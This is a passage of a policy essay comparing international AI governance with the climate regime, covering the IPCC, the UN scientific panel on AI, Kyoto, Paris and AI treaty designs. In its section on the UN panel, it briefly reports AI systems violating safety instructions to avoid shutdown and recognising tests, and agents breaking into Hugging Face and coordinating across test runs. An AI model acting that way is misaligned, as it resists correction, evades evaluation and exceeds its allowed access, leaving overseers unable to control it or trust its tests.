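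James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts the premise that both the Manhattan Project's advocates and its critics accept. He expects AI to leave nuclear deterrence intact, because no state could test a perfect first strike and defenders could respond with decoys, concealment and other delivery systems. If he is right, W is much smaller than the racers think, and states have less reason to race or to bomb a rival's data centres. But his argument would help only if governments believed it. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack even if the breakthrough was imaginary.

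The Manhattan trap argument is therefore much more persuasive to people who expect a decisive advantage than to a government that wants the economic and military benefits of a general lead in AI. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish seeking such a lead from racing to superintelligence.

### Washington and Beijing in September 2026

When reporters asked Trump about going no further with Xi than a hotline, he said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to The Irish Times. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not turn into global governance.

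In these models, a long lead isn't an obvious reason to refuse cooperation. In the one by Roussel and colleagues, a leader who fears catastrophe and expects to win can risk pausing, while a close race pushes both sides to go as fast as they can. The United States may not have a long lead. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. Trump's remark does make sense if he thinks the danger is small, because sharing would then give away part of a prize he expects to win whole. Tan's remedy is to share the prize, which Trump declined to do.

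China's position was different but no closer to pacing. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering". Yet China, unlike the United States, still wanted a global framework. Its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology, referring to Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China.

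A model with two choices, pace or race, can't quite represent this, because sharing control over the rules is different from slowing down, and a country that is behind has reason to want only shared control. A UN framework would give China a say over American technology, whereas a slowdown could preserve the American lead. The United States, being ahead, stands to lose from shared control and perhaps from a slowdown too. Each government's statements are therefore roughly what one would expect from its position in the race, which makes them weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks racing is.

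They also don't show which problem diplomats must solve. A president who believes q is low and one who believes it is high but expects China to cheat will both refuse to slow down. The first needs evidence of danger, and the second needs a way to verify that China is complying. Leicht and Singer report that the science of verification is still young, and that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace development.

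China may have reason to restrain its own AI developers whatever the United States does. Lee points out that the Communist Party cares about social stability at least as much as about catching up, and that China recently issued a new version of its AI safety framework. If advanced AI threatened the party's hold on power, China might control it without a treaty, just as the industrial countries would have banned ozone-destroying chemicals without one. Scott Singer thinks China's rejection of pacing reflects its rivalry with the United States and could change as Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. American companies have already found such behaviour in theirs, and several of their leaders asked for a slowdown, but by mid-September Trump had indicated he wasn't interested.

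## Shared scientific assessment: the climate panel and its AI counterparts

A president who thinks an AI race is safe will change course only if he is convinced that it isn't, and he is unlikely to believe a rival who tells him so. Climate policy addresses this problem by having experts from many countries review the evidence together and report to all governments at once. AI governance has so far copied this part of the climate regime more fully than any other.

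### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. It assesses what scientists have already published, and governments take part at nearly every stage. Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, who have both worked on its reports, describe the procedure in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024):

1. Governments and the IPCC's Bureau, a group of 34 elected scientists, nominate experts who draft an outline. Governments then approve the outline.
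2. Governments and the Bureau nominate authors. Each chapter has two or three coordinating lead authors and 10 to 20 lead authors, and the IPCC pays none of them.
3. The authors meet about four times and write a first draft for other scientists to review. Almost anyone with some expertise can apply to comment. Governments comment on the second draft.
4. A smaller group of authors condenses the report into a Summary for Policymakers of 35 to 50 pages. Government delegates go through it sentence by sentence and, by tradition, approve it by consensus.

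Governments "accept" the long chapters behind the summary, which according to the IPCC (2024) means that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line. Authors may later change a chapter to match the approved summary, so an edit that a government secures in the summary can also change the chapter.

The IPCC's assessments are inexpensive but slow. The panel has a staff of 14 and an annual budget of about $8.5 million, because most authors work on the reports in their spare time. A major report takes up to four years, and a full set comes out every five to seven years. The latest report on climate impacts alone cites 34,000 articles, and its writers answered 62,000 review comments.

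### What approval buys and what it costs

A government whose delegates have agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary as the opinion of activists or foreigners. Negotiators can quote it to one another without first arguing about the science. According to Liverman and Sokona, government approval was part of the design because the United States and some other countries wanted some control over the assessments. A government can still withdraw from the process altogether, as the United States has since done with climate bodies.

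In return, governments get many chances to weaken the text. *Governmental Approval*, a Cambridge University Press chapter, describes how oil-producing countries have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel". Disputes begin with the outline, years before anyone drafts a summary. Scientists sometimes tone down their own conclusions because they expect objections. The IPCC also avoids blaming particular countries or companies and reports emissions by sector instead. Another Cambridge chapter, *Politics of Approval*, says that governments often receive the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the approval session opens. Delegates and scientists then work around the clock for days.

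Governments also decide when the climate panel's reports are due. In 2025, many wanted the next reports finished in time for 2028, when the members of the Paris Agreement will review their collective progress, but others wanted more time to read the drafts. They failed to agree and again postponed the decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

### Two assessments for AI

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Britain's technology department published an interim version, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, and the first full report followed in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 and drew on more than 100 experts. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and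 Turing Award winner, chairs the report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a firmer legal basis. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all member states. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 seats, according to the panel's *FAQ*. No country may have more than two members, and members must disclose potential conflicts of interest. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

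That consensus was gone by February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

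| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, impacts and responses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Authors | Unpaid scientists, 10–20 lead authors per chapter | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Role of governments | Approve the outline and every line of the summary | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members, but do not approve the findings |
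| Speed | Full set every five to seven years | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 | Yearly report, plus briefs at any time |

The UN panel could publish a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting, because it did not need line-by-line approval from governments. But the United States can reject the report without disputing any sentence in it, since Washington never agreed to the text and voted against appointing the people who wrote it.

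Some caution remained even though governments were kept out of the drafting. Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The two AI assessments also don't independently confirm each other, since Bengio leads both and the UN report cites the other one for several of its main claims.

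### The preliminary findings

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One study found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months.

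The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less trustworthy.

Its figures on concentration bear on who would have to join any agreement. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves.

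The panel declined to draw conclusions on several subjects. It could not determine whether productivity gains on single tasks will lead to gains across an economy, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. The panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence about which ones work.

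The General Assembly barred the panel from military matters, so the report leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping that science will slow an AI race, because military advantage is a large part of what governments think they could win. The panel can inform them about the dangers of racing but not about that advantage.

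In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026) objects that much of the panel's subject isn't scientific. He points out that the report criticises the concentration of AI in a few firms while recommending that poorer countries adopt AI quickly, which would require investment from those same firms. He argues that deciding what counts as an opportunity is a political judgement. His objection is right about the passages on development and investment, but it is much weaker against the findings on whether agents obey instructions, because researchers can test that.

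The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities there, which IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce anything. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 and will inform the second Dialogue, in New York that May, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

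### Does shared science lead to action?

Guterres expected the Geneva meeting to begin turning science into shared action. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). This assumes that ignorance, or disagreement about the facts, has been an important reason for inaction.

Ozone and climate make a useful comparison because their scientific assessments were so similar. The World Meteorological Organization produced ozone assessments in 1985, 1988 and 1989, and many of the scientists involved later became IPCC authors. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before two of the three reports had come out, and later phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer.

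Climate scientists have had far longer to make their case. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, highlighted many uncertainties, while its latest concludes that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". Meanwhile, annual greenhouse gas emissions rose from about 38 billion tonnes in 1988 to almost 55 billion in 2022, Liverman and Sokona note.

So governments did more about ozone than about climate change, with less science. If a lack of agreed facts had been the main obstacle, one would expect the reverse. Barrett's explanation, that a ban was in each industrial country's own interest, fits better. A government can learn from a scientific assessment what it would gain from a stable climate and still leave other countries to cut emissions.

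Two cases can't settle much, and nobody knows what emissions would have been without the IPCC. Its first report played a key role in creating the 1992 climate convention. In 2018, at governments' request, it published a report on warming of 1.5°C, which found that the world would need to halve emissions by 2030 to have a good chance of staying below that level. The EU then tightened its 2030 target to 55% below 1990 levels, and companies made pledges too. These effects on promises are easier to trace than effects on emissions. Still, the record is enough to reject the strong version of the claim, that governments will act once they share the facts.

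One IPCC task force does less conspicuous work that may matter more for AI. It develops the methods that countries use to count their emissions. Without common methods, nobody could compare two countries' pledges or check whether either had kept its own. The UN panel describes methods for evaluating AI as critically underdeveloped. It might do more good by helping governments agree on how to test a model than by issuing another warning.

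Shared science may do more for cooperation on AI than on climate, where better evidence leaves the incentive to free-ride unchanged. In the two-state race, evidence that raised both governments' estimate of the chance of disaster from 10% to 30% would turn their prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

Both governments would have to believe the evidence, though, and the United States voted against the AI panel. An IPCC-style approval procedure is meant to solve this problem, but it requires governments to be willing to take part. The United States joined the climate panel in 1988 to gain control over its assessments, but in 2026 it preferred to stay out of the AI panel and object.

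### Evidence that companies hold

Liverman and Sokona ask whether the most important knowledge about AI's risks exists in open, peer-reviewed literature. The equivalent knowledge about climate mostly does, because thousands of scientists publish measurements of the same atmosphere and no company can withhold the temperature record.

AI developers know things about their models that nobody else does. They largely design the safety tests for their own products, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The UN panel says that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some promising methods look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, but outsiders can't use them on a closed model without deeper access than they normally get.

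Developers could remedy this by giving outside evaluators that access, and some have begun to let evaluators work inside the company. This helps a scientific panel only if the evaluators can publish what they find, including findings that embarrass the company. Other companies may refuse, and the panel can't compel them to hand over data. It will therefore know most about the frontier developers that cooperate most, which may not be the ones governments most need to hear about.

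### Findings that date within months

If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows three- to eightfold in a year. Over a six-year IPCC cycle, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate. The trend may not last that long, but an assessment on the climate panel's timetable would describe systems no longer in use.

The UN panel's answer is the thematic brief. The first appeared on 21 September 2026, only about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and coordinated across separate test runs, according to Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up*. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that three conditions for losing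 control of AI had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

The brief names OpenAI in its title, and under the IPCC's procedure American delegates would have had to approve its summary. It is hard to imagine them doing so within two months, if ever. The brief is therefore a fairly good example of what the panel gained by leaving governments out.

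Publishing quickly from unreviewed sources exposes the panel to more criticism. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and its July report relies on many preprints, company documents and blog posts, because peer-reviewed articles on recent models often don't exist yet. An early mistake could do lasting damage. In 2009 hackers released emails between IPCC authors, and critics used them to accuse the scientists of bias. Liverman and Sokona say the scandal partly derailed that year's climate summit in Copenhagen, even though the scientists had answered the accusations robustly.

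A sensible compromise would be to publish facts quickly, such as what happened in an incident or how models score on a test, and to take longer over judgements about what those facts imply. The panel can do this through its mix of briefs and yearly reports, although the September brief contained both facts and judgements.

### Experts who disagree

Climate scientists argue about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but hardly any doubt that it causes warming. The IPCC can therefore handle most disagreement by attaching a level of confidence or a likelihood to each conclusion. AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are realistic at all, so a panel that includes only what nearly everyone accepts will have little to say about the risks that matter most to a decision about racing. The September brief, for example, neither predicts a severe loss of control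 nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. That is a fair reading of the evidence, but it gives a president no way to tell whether the risk is 10% or 30%.

The panel's mandate covers disagreements as well as consensus, so it could publish the range of its 40 members' estimates for a given risk, with the reasons of those at either end. Governments would learn more from this than from a sentence cautious enough for all 40 to accept, and they could later check whose estimates had proved accurate.

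Open disagreement makes it easier for a government to pick the expert it likes. It may also weaken cooperation, since players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments gave much less when they didn't know the threshold for disaster. But a panel that hid the disagreement would be claiming knowledge it lacks, and rival governments have their own experts who would point this out. Climate diplomacy also began despite admitted uncertainty. Two years after the IPCC published its tentative first report, 154 governments approved a climate convention, though it left the expensive commitments for later.

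## Framework treaties, binding targets and national pledges

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments approved in 1992, was easy to join because it required little. Its aim is to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level. Members must count and report their emissions and adopt policies to limit them, but none has a binding target. The Conference of the Parties (COP), a yearly meeting, can adopt further treaties that each member is free to refuse. The US Senate approved the convention with no votes against, and 198 parties have joined, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*.

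Governments have since tried two ways of adding commitments: binding targets at Kyoto and self-chosen pledges in Paris.

### Kyoto's penalty and the way around it

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below 1990 levels on average. Each country had an emissions allowance and could sell part of it. A country that exceeded its allowance had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period and lost the right to sell in the meantime.

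But governments had yet to negotiate the next period's allowances, so a country that expected to lose 13 units could offset the penalty by insisting on an allowance of 113 instead of 100. It could also refuse a target for the next period, or leave the protocol on a year's notice. The penalty was not legally binding either, because making it binding required an amendment that governments never adopted.

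Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above that level. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw, saying that compliance would cost around 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so Canada never faced the penalty for missing its target.

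The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol. Five months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. American politicians feared that capping emissions at home would put the country at a disadvantage against China, which had joined without any duty to cut its own. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, blames negotiators who were too optimistic about what was politically acceptable in the United States.

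The American refusal gave Russia unexpected power, because the protocol could no longer take effect without Russian ratification. The rich countries that ratified it had to account for at least 55% of the rich world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

Formal compliance with the Kyoto Protocol was nearly perfect among the countries that kept their targets, but global emissions went on rising. Perlo's statement that many countries missed their targets is only partly right. Nine of these countries emitted more than they had promised but bought enough credits elsewhere to comply. Several formerly communist countries complied without deliberate effort because their heavy industry had collapsed in the 1990s.

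### Paris and the three-way trade-off

Under the Paris Agreement, countries make a new climate pledge every five years. Each pledge should go further than the last, but countries have no legal duty to reach their targets. Experts check their progress reports, other governments can ask questions, and a committee can offer help, but not penalties, to countries that fall behind. Governments also review their collective progress every five years, without grading individual countries.

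| | 1992 convention | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Nearly universal | Wide, but only rich countries had targets, and the United States stayed out | Nearly universal |
| Ambition | Reporting and general policies | About 5% below 1990, on average | Whatever each country chooses |
| If a country misses its target | It has none to miss | It owes 1.3 tonnes for every excess tonne | Questions and offers of help |

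Treaty designers want many members, demanding commitments and high compliance, but they usually have to give up some of one to get more of another. Barrett's model explains part of this trade-off, since the more a treaty requires, the more a country gains by staying outside. Penalties for missing a target give governments that are unsure of meeting it a further reason not to accept it. Letting countries choose their own pledges brings those governments in but makes the commitments less ambitious.

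National pledges also make compliance harder to interpret, since a government can guarantee success by promising very little. Analysts thought China could easily meet its 2035 target of cutting emissions by at least 7%, while Russia and Türkiye submitted pledges that looked weaker than their existing policies, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Ranking countries by whether they kept their pledges would put Russia well ahead of the United States, which had promised a 61% cut from its 2005 level by 2035 and had achieved 17% when it dropped the target.

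### What Paris has achieved

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the UN projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 under the policies of the time. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now projects 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by 0.8% a year since.

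It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the treaty. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts, and people would have bought cheap solar panels without any treaty. But subsidies helped make the panels cheap, and UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). UNEP's 2025 warming projections were about 0.3°C lower than those of the year before, but updated methods accounted for a third of the drop, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming* (2025).

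The pledges are also too small. If countries carry out their latest ones in full, emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% below their 2025 level. Staying below 2°C would take a cut of 24%, according to UNEP's summary, republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do, and returning to that level by 2100 would take a cut of 45%. Even if the pledges are met, 2035 emissions will be 6 billion tonnes too high for the 2°C goal and 16 billion tonnes too high for the return to 1.5°C. Total emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes.

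Two of UNEP's figures improved largely because UNEP changed how it calculated them. The 16 billion would have been 25 billion on the previous year's benchmark, which UNEP replaced because the path it described had become impossible. The gap between pledges and policies also narrowed, mainly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge. Figures on AI pledges could be distorted in the same way, since they would look better if members loosened the goal or if the member furthest from its promise withdrew.

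Many pledges for 2035 arrived late or not at all. Only 60 parties had submitted or announced one by the end of September 2025, though the original deadline was in February. A year later, about a third of countries still had not submitted one.

### The American withdrawals

The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month it had announced that it would leave 66 international organisations, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC. It then gave formal notice that it was leaving the UNFCCC, so it remains a member until 27 February 2027. It had already stopped paying, and it submitted no emissions data in 2025. Legal experts doubt whether a president alone can take the country out of the convention, according to Swissinfo's *Five ways Trump's climate rollback could affect the world*. The IPCC has no treaty of its own, so leaving it requires no waiting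 period.

Switzerland's climate ambassador told Swissinfo that no other government had announced a withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and that the agreement still covered almost 90% of global emissions. The change in American policy will do limited damage. The report's lead author estimates that it will add nearly 0.2°F (about 0.1°C) to warming by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026).

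A US withdrawal would weaken an AI agreement more than a climate agreement, because the United States produces only about 13% of annual carbon dioxide emissions but has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters.

### The failed pact in Antalya

COP31, held in Antalya, ended on 22 November 2026 without its planned political declaration. The final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, and the EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

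Accounts differ on who was at fault. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU and say that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites sources in the conference presidency who said that Saudi Arabia had agreed to a reference to fossil fuels, and that the EU then objected to the trade provisions. Saudi Arabia and Russia blocked a separate decision on cutting emissions.

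Governments agreed on 36 agenda items at COP31, so "collapse", the word in several headlines, is too strong. The conference ended without a declaration, but COPs don't need one, and most of them before 2021 didn't produce one, according to Mynet's *Antalya'da düzenlenen COP31 sona erdi*. For anyone who wants to copy Paris, two of the failures that Chatterjee and Kung list are more worrying than the missing declaration. Governments could not agree on guidance about the features of national pledges, eleven years after they chose to rely on them. They also failed to agree on how the UNFCCC should make decisions. Its rules of procedure are still a draft because members never settled when they could vote, so nearly everything requires consensus.

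### A framework convention for AI

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework convention on AI safeguards as one option to explore, and said the world might also need a body to set common technical standards, according to The Irish Times. Such a convention could define terms, require members to report serious incidents and develop common methods for testing models, which would be worth having even if no protocol followed.

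If members of an AI framework treaty postponed agreeing on a voting rule, as climate negotiators did, any member could later block a protocol. Postponing the commitments would also slow the process. The Kyoto Protocol was adopted five years after the climate convention and took another eight to enter into force.

In 1992 the UN climate convention imposed few enough duties to win unanimous support in the US Senate. The same approach probably wouldn't win US support for an AI convention now, because the Trump administration objects to any global governance of AI. China might well join, since it has asked for a global framework based on consensus. But a convention that included China and not the United States could deter other countries. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that Washington would be suspicious of any country that followed a Chinese-led process, and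 that middle powers can't risk losing access to American chips and models.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a narrower framework convention on AI. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

### Treaties with a trigger

Researchers have published bolder drafts, most of which use compute to decide which models to regulate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares them. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set the initial threshold at 10²¹ operations and have governments meet at least once a year to revise it. That is ten thousand times lower than the 10²⁵ operations above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ operations, and would let nobody train them above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The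 framework convention drafted by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues sets no numerical threshold. It would reserve development beyond a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint laboratory, and prohibit it beyond an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist.

Scholefield and her co-authors propose a conditional treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. This makes the treaty attractive to governments that disagree about the danger. One that thinks the risk is small could sign expecting the institutes never to order a pause, and a more worried one could sign because the institutes might order one.

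The disagreement would return as soon as the institutes had to judge a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a model as safe, so an ambiguous result is likely. A treaty would postpone its most important decision if it didn't settle whether a model must be proven safe or proven dangerous. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify intervening. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply evidence that it is safe. An ambiguous result would let work continue under Righetti's approach but stop it under theirs.

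A treaty's entry into force could also depend on who joins, as Kyoto's did. If an AI treaty took effect only when its members held 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters, neither the United States, with 75%, nor China, with 15%, would have any duties until both had ratified. This would remove the fear of slowing down alone, which prevents cooperation in an assurance game. It would not persuade a government that prefers to race, and because either country could keep the treaty from taking effect, both would have the bargaining power that Russia had over Kyoto.

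### Company promises as pledge and review

AI companies have already tried something close to the Paris Agreement model. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

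The companies set their own thresholds, much as countries set their own targets. By March 2025 about a dozen of the twenty had published a framework, a higher proportion than countries achieved with their 2035 pledges. But no outside experts were responsible for reviewing the frameworks, and companies could weaken them later. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. This is reasonable in an assurance game, but it means that one careless developer could lead the others to weaken their commitments.

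Legislators had learned from the voluntary commitments what companies were able to promise, and in 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

### A national AI pledge, worked through

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, wants governments to make similar promises. She lists the elements of an agreement in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, including incident reporting, shared evaluation standards and protection of model weights. Suppose a country with three frontier developers turned part of her list into a pledge for 2027 and 2028. The numbers here are invented.

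| Subject | What the government promises | What reviewers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The pledge applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Developers' training records |
| Testing | Independent testers get 30 days with each model before release | Dates of access and release |
| Incidents | Other governments hear of serious incidents within 72 hours | Reports, set against incidents that became public |
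| Security | Outsiders audit the protection of model weights every year | Summaries of the audits |
| Access | Researchers from poorer countries get 2% of publicly owned compute | Hours they used |

Safety institutes from two other countries could write the review, and all members could discuss it at a yearly meeting. The UN's scientific panel could assess whether the pledges together were enough.

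Suppose that in March 2028 a developer hears of a rival's launch and gives the testers six days instead of 30. The reviewers would notice, because dates are easy to check. The government would explain that its industry was under exceptional pressure, and a committee would offer advice on scheduling. Nothing more would happen under Paris rules, and by the time of the meeting people might have been using the model for months. The government could then lower its next pledge to five days and meet it.

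If the government had first put the 30-day period into national law, a regulator could fine the developer or block the release, and the foreign reviewers would mainly check that the regulator did its job. The pledge's value would depend on domestic politics, as it does with climate pledges.

Palacio would add to the Paris model independent testing, borrowed from nuclear agreements, and political bodies able to penalize members that ignore their commitments. This would make for a stronger agreement, but nearly every country joined Paris because it lacked such enforcement. An AI agreement might need only a few members, provided they were the right ones. However, the United States, which matters most, is also the most likely to refuse outside testing and penalties.

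### Do AI summits repeat the mistakes of the COPs?

Perlo, writing after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, wants the next summit to open serious talks on binding rules while the science is still unsettled, as climate negotiators did in the 1990s. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's declaration, and he thought the mood there had turned against regulation. Climate negotiators needed 21 COPs to reach the 2015 Paris Agreement, whose central promises are not binding. Perlo grants that the comparison is imperfect, because security rivalry is fiercer over AI and only a few countries control the most advanced computing.

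Perlo is right that the AI summits drifted. Leicht attributes this to their early success, because once more governments cared about AI, they stopped going along with Britain's narrow focus on safety, and France then dropped it. But the history Perlo cites doesn't support his remedy of a binding treaty. The Kyoto Protocol was binding, and it failed to hold the countries that found it too costly. For the United States to ratify a binding AI treaty drafted at a summit, the Senate would have to approve it, which was also an obstacle for Kyoto.

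No treaty obliges anyone to attend the AI summits, report to them or continue the previous year's work, so each host can change the subject. If the COP in Antalya failed, climate diplomats would still know when they would meet again, what remained on the agenda and how much each country had reported emitting. A small permanent secretariat with a duty to follow up the Seoul commitments would do more to fix this than another declaration.

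Leicht's more basic objection is that the United States needs little from a treaty, since it could regulate its own developers whenever it wanted, and that governments' views of AI change faster than they can negotiate. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as a technical product law and nearly failed once AI became politically important. Leicht also complained that most governments had no idea how much AI mattered. That complaint is now out of date, since many leaders raised the subject at the UN in September 2026, but his account of American incentives still applies.

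### Who pays, and who gets access

The climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that rich countries should act first and help pay for action elsewhere, because they caused most of the early warming and can afford more. The United States accounts for about a quarter of historic carbon dioxide emissions. Kyoto applied the principle through a fixed list of countries with targets, which made less sense as China grew. In 2023 the US House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to stop treating China as a developing country. The Paris Agreement avoided the dispute by letting each country decide its own share, though rich countries still have to provide finance.

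Governments have been slow to pay for climate commitments. At COP31 they pledged about $50 million to a fund for adapting to climate change, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). A year earlier they had promised to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but at COP31 they could not agree on the baseline. A separate fund for climate damage has received requests from 119 countries for about $2.8 billion.

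For AI, the equivalent question is who can use advanced models and the chips that run them. China's ambassador to the UN complained in September 2026 that a few powers were trying to monopolise technological advantages. Governments have not always fought hard over access, however. The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025, which its successor dropped, sorted countries into three tiers and allowed only the top tier unlimited chip imports. India was in the middle tier, and the EU's members were split between two tiers. Leicht was surprised at how little any of these governments bargained.

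The climate bargain only partly fits AI because poorer countries would be giving up something different. Limiting climate change requires them to forgo cheap coal, and climate finance compensates them. Most have no frontier AI developer to restrain, so an AI treaty would restrict them little at first. They could reasonably ask for a share of AI's benefits in return for supporting rules that protect the position of those leading in AI.

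Sharing AI technology can also work against safety, whereas paying for solar panels reduces emissions. A large shipment of advanced chips could create another frontier developer, and protection against misuse is only as good as the least careful developer's safeguards. Access to finished models, or to computing time in someone else's data centre, carries less of this risk because the provider can set conditions and cut off users who break them. But poorer countries may not want to depend on access that a provider can restrict or withdraw.

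## Trade restrictions against outsiders

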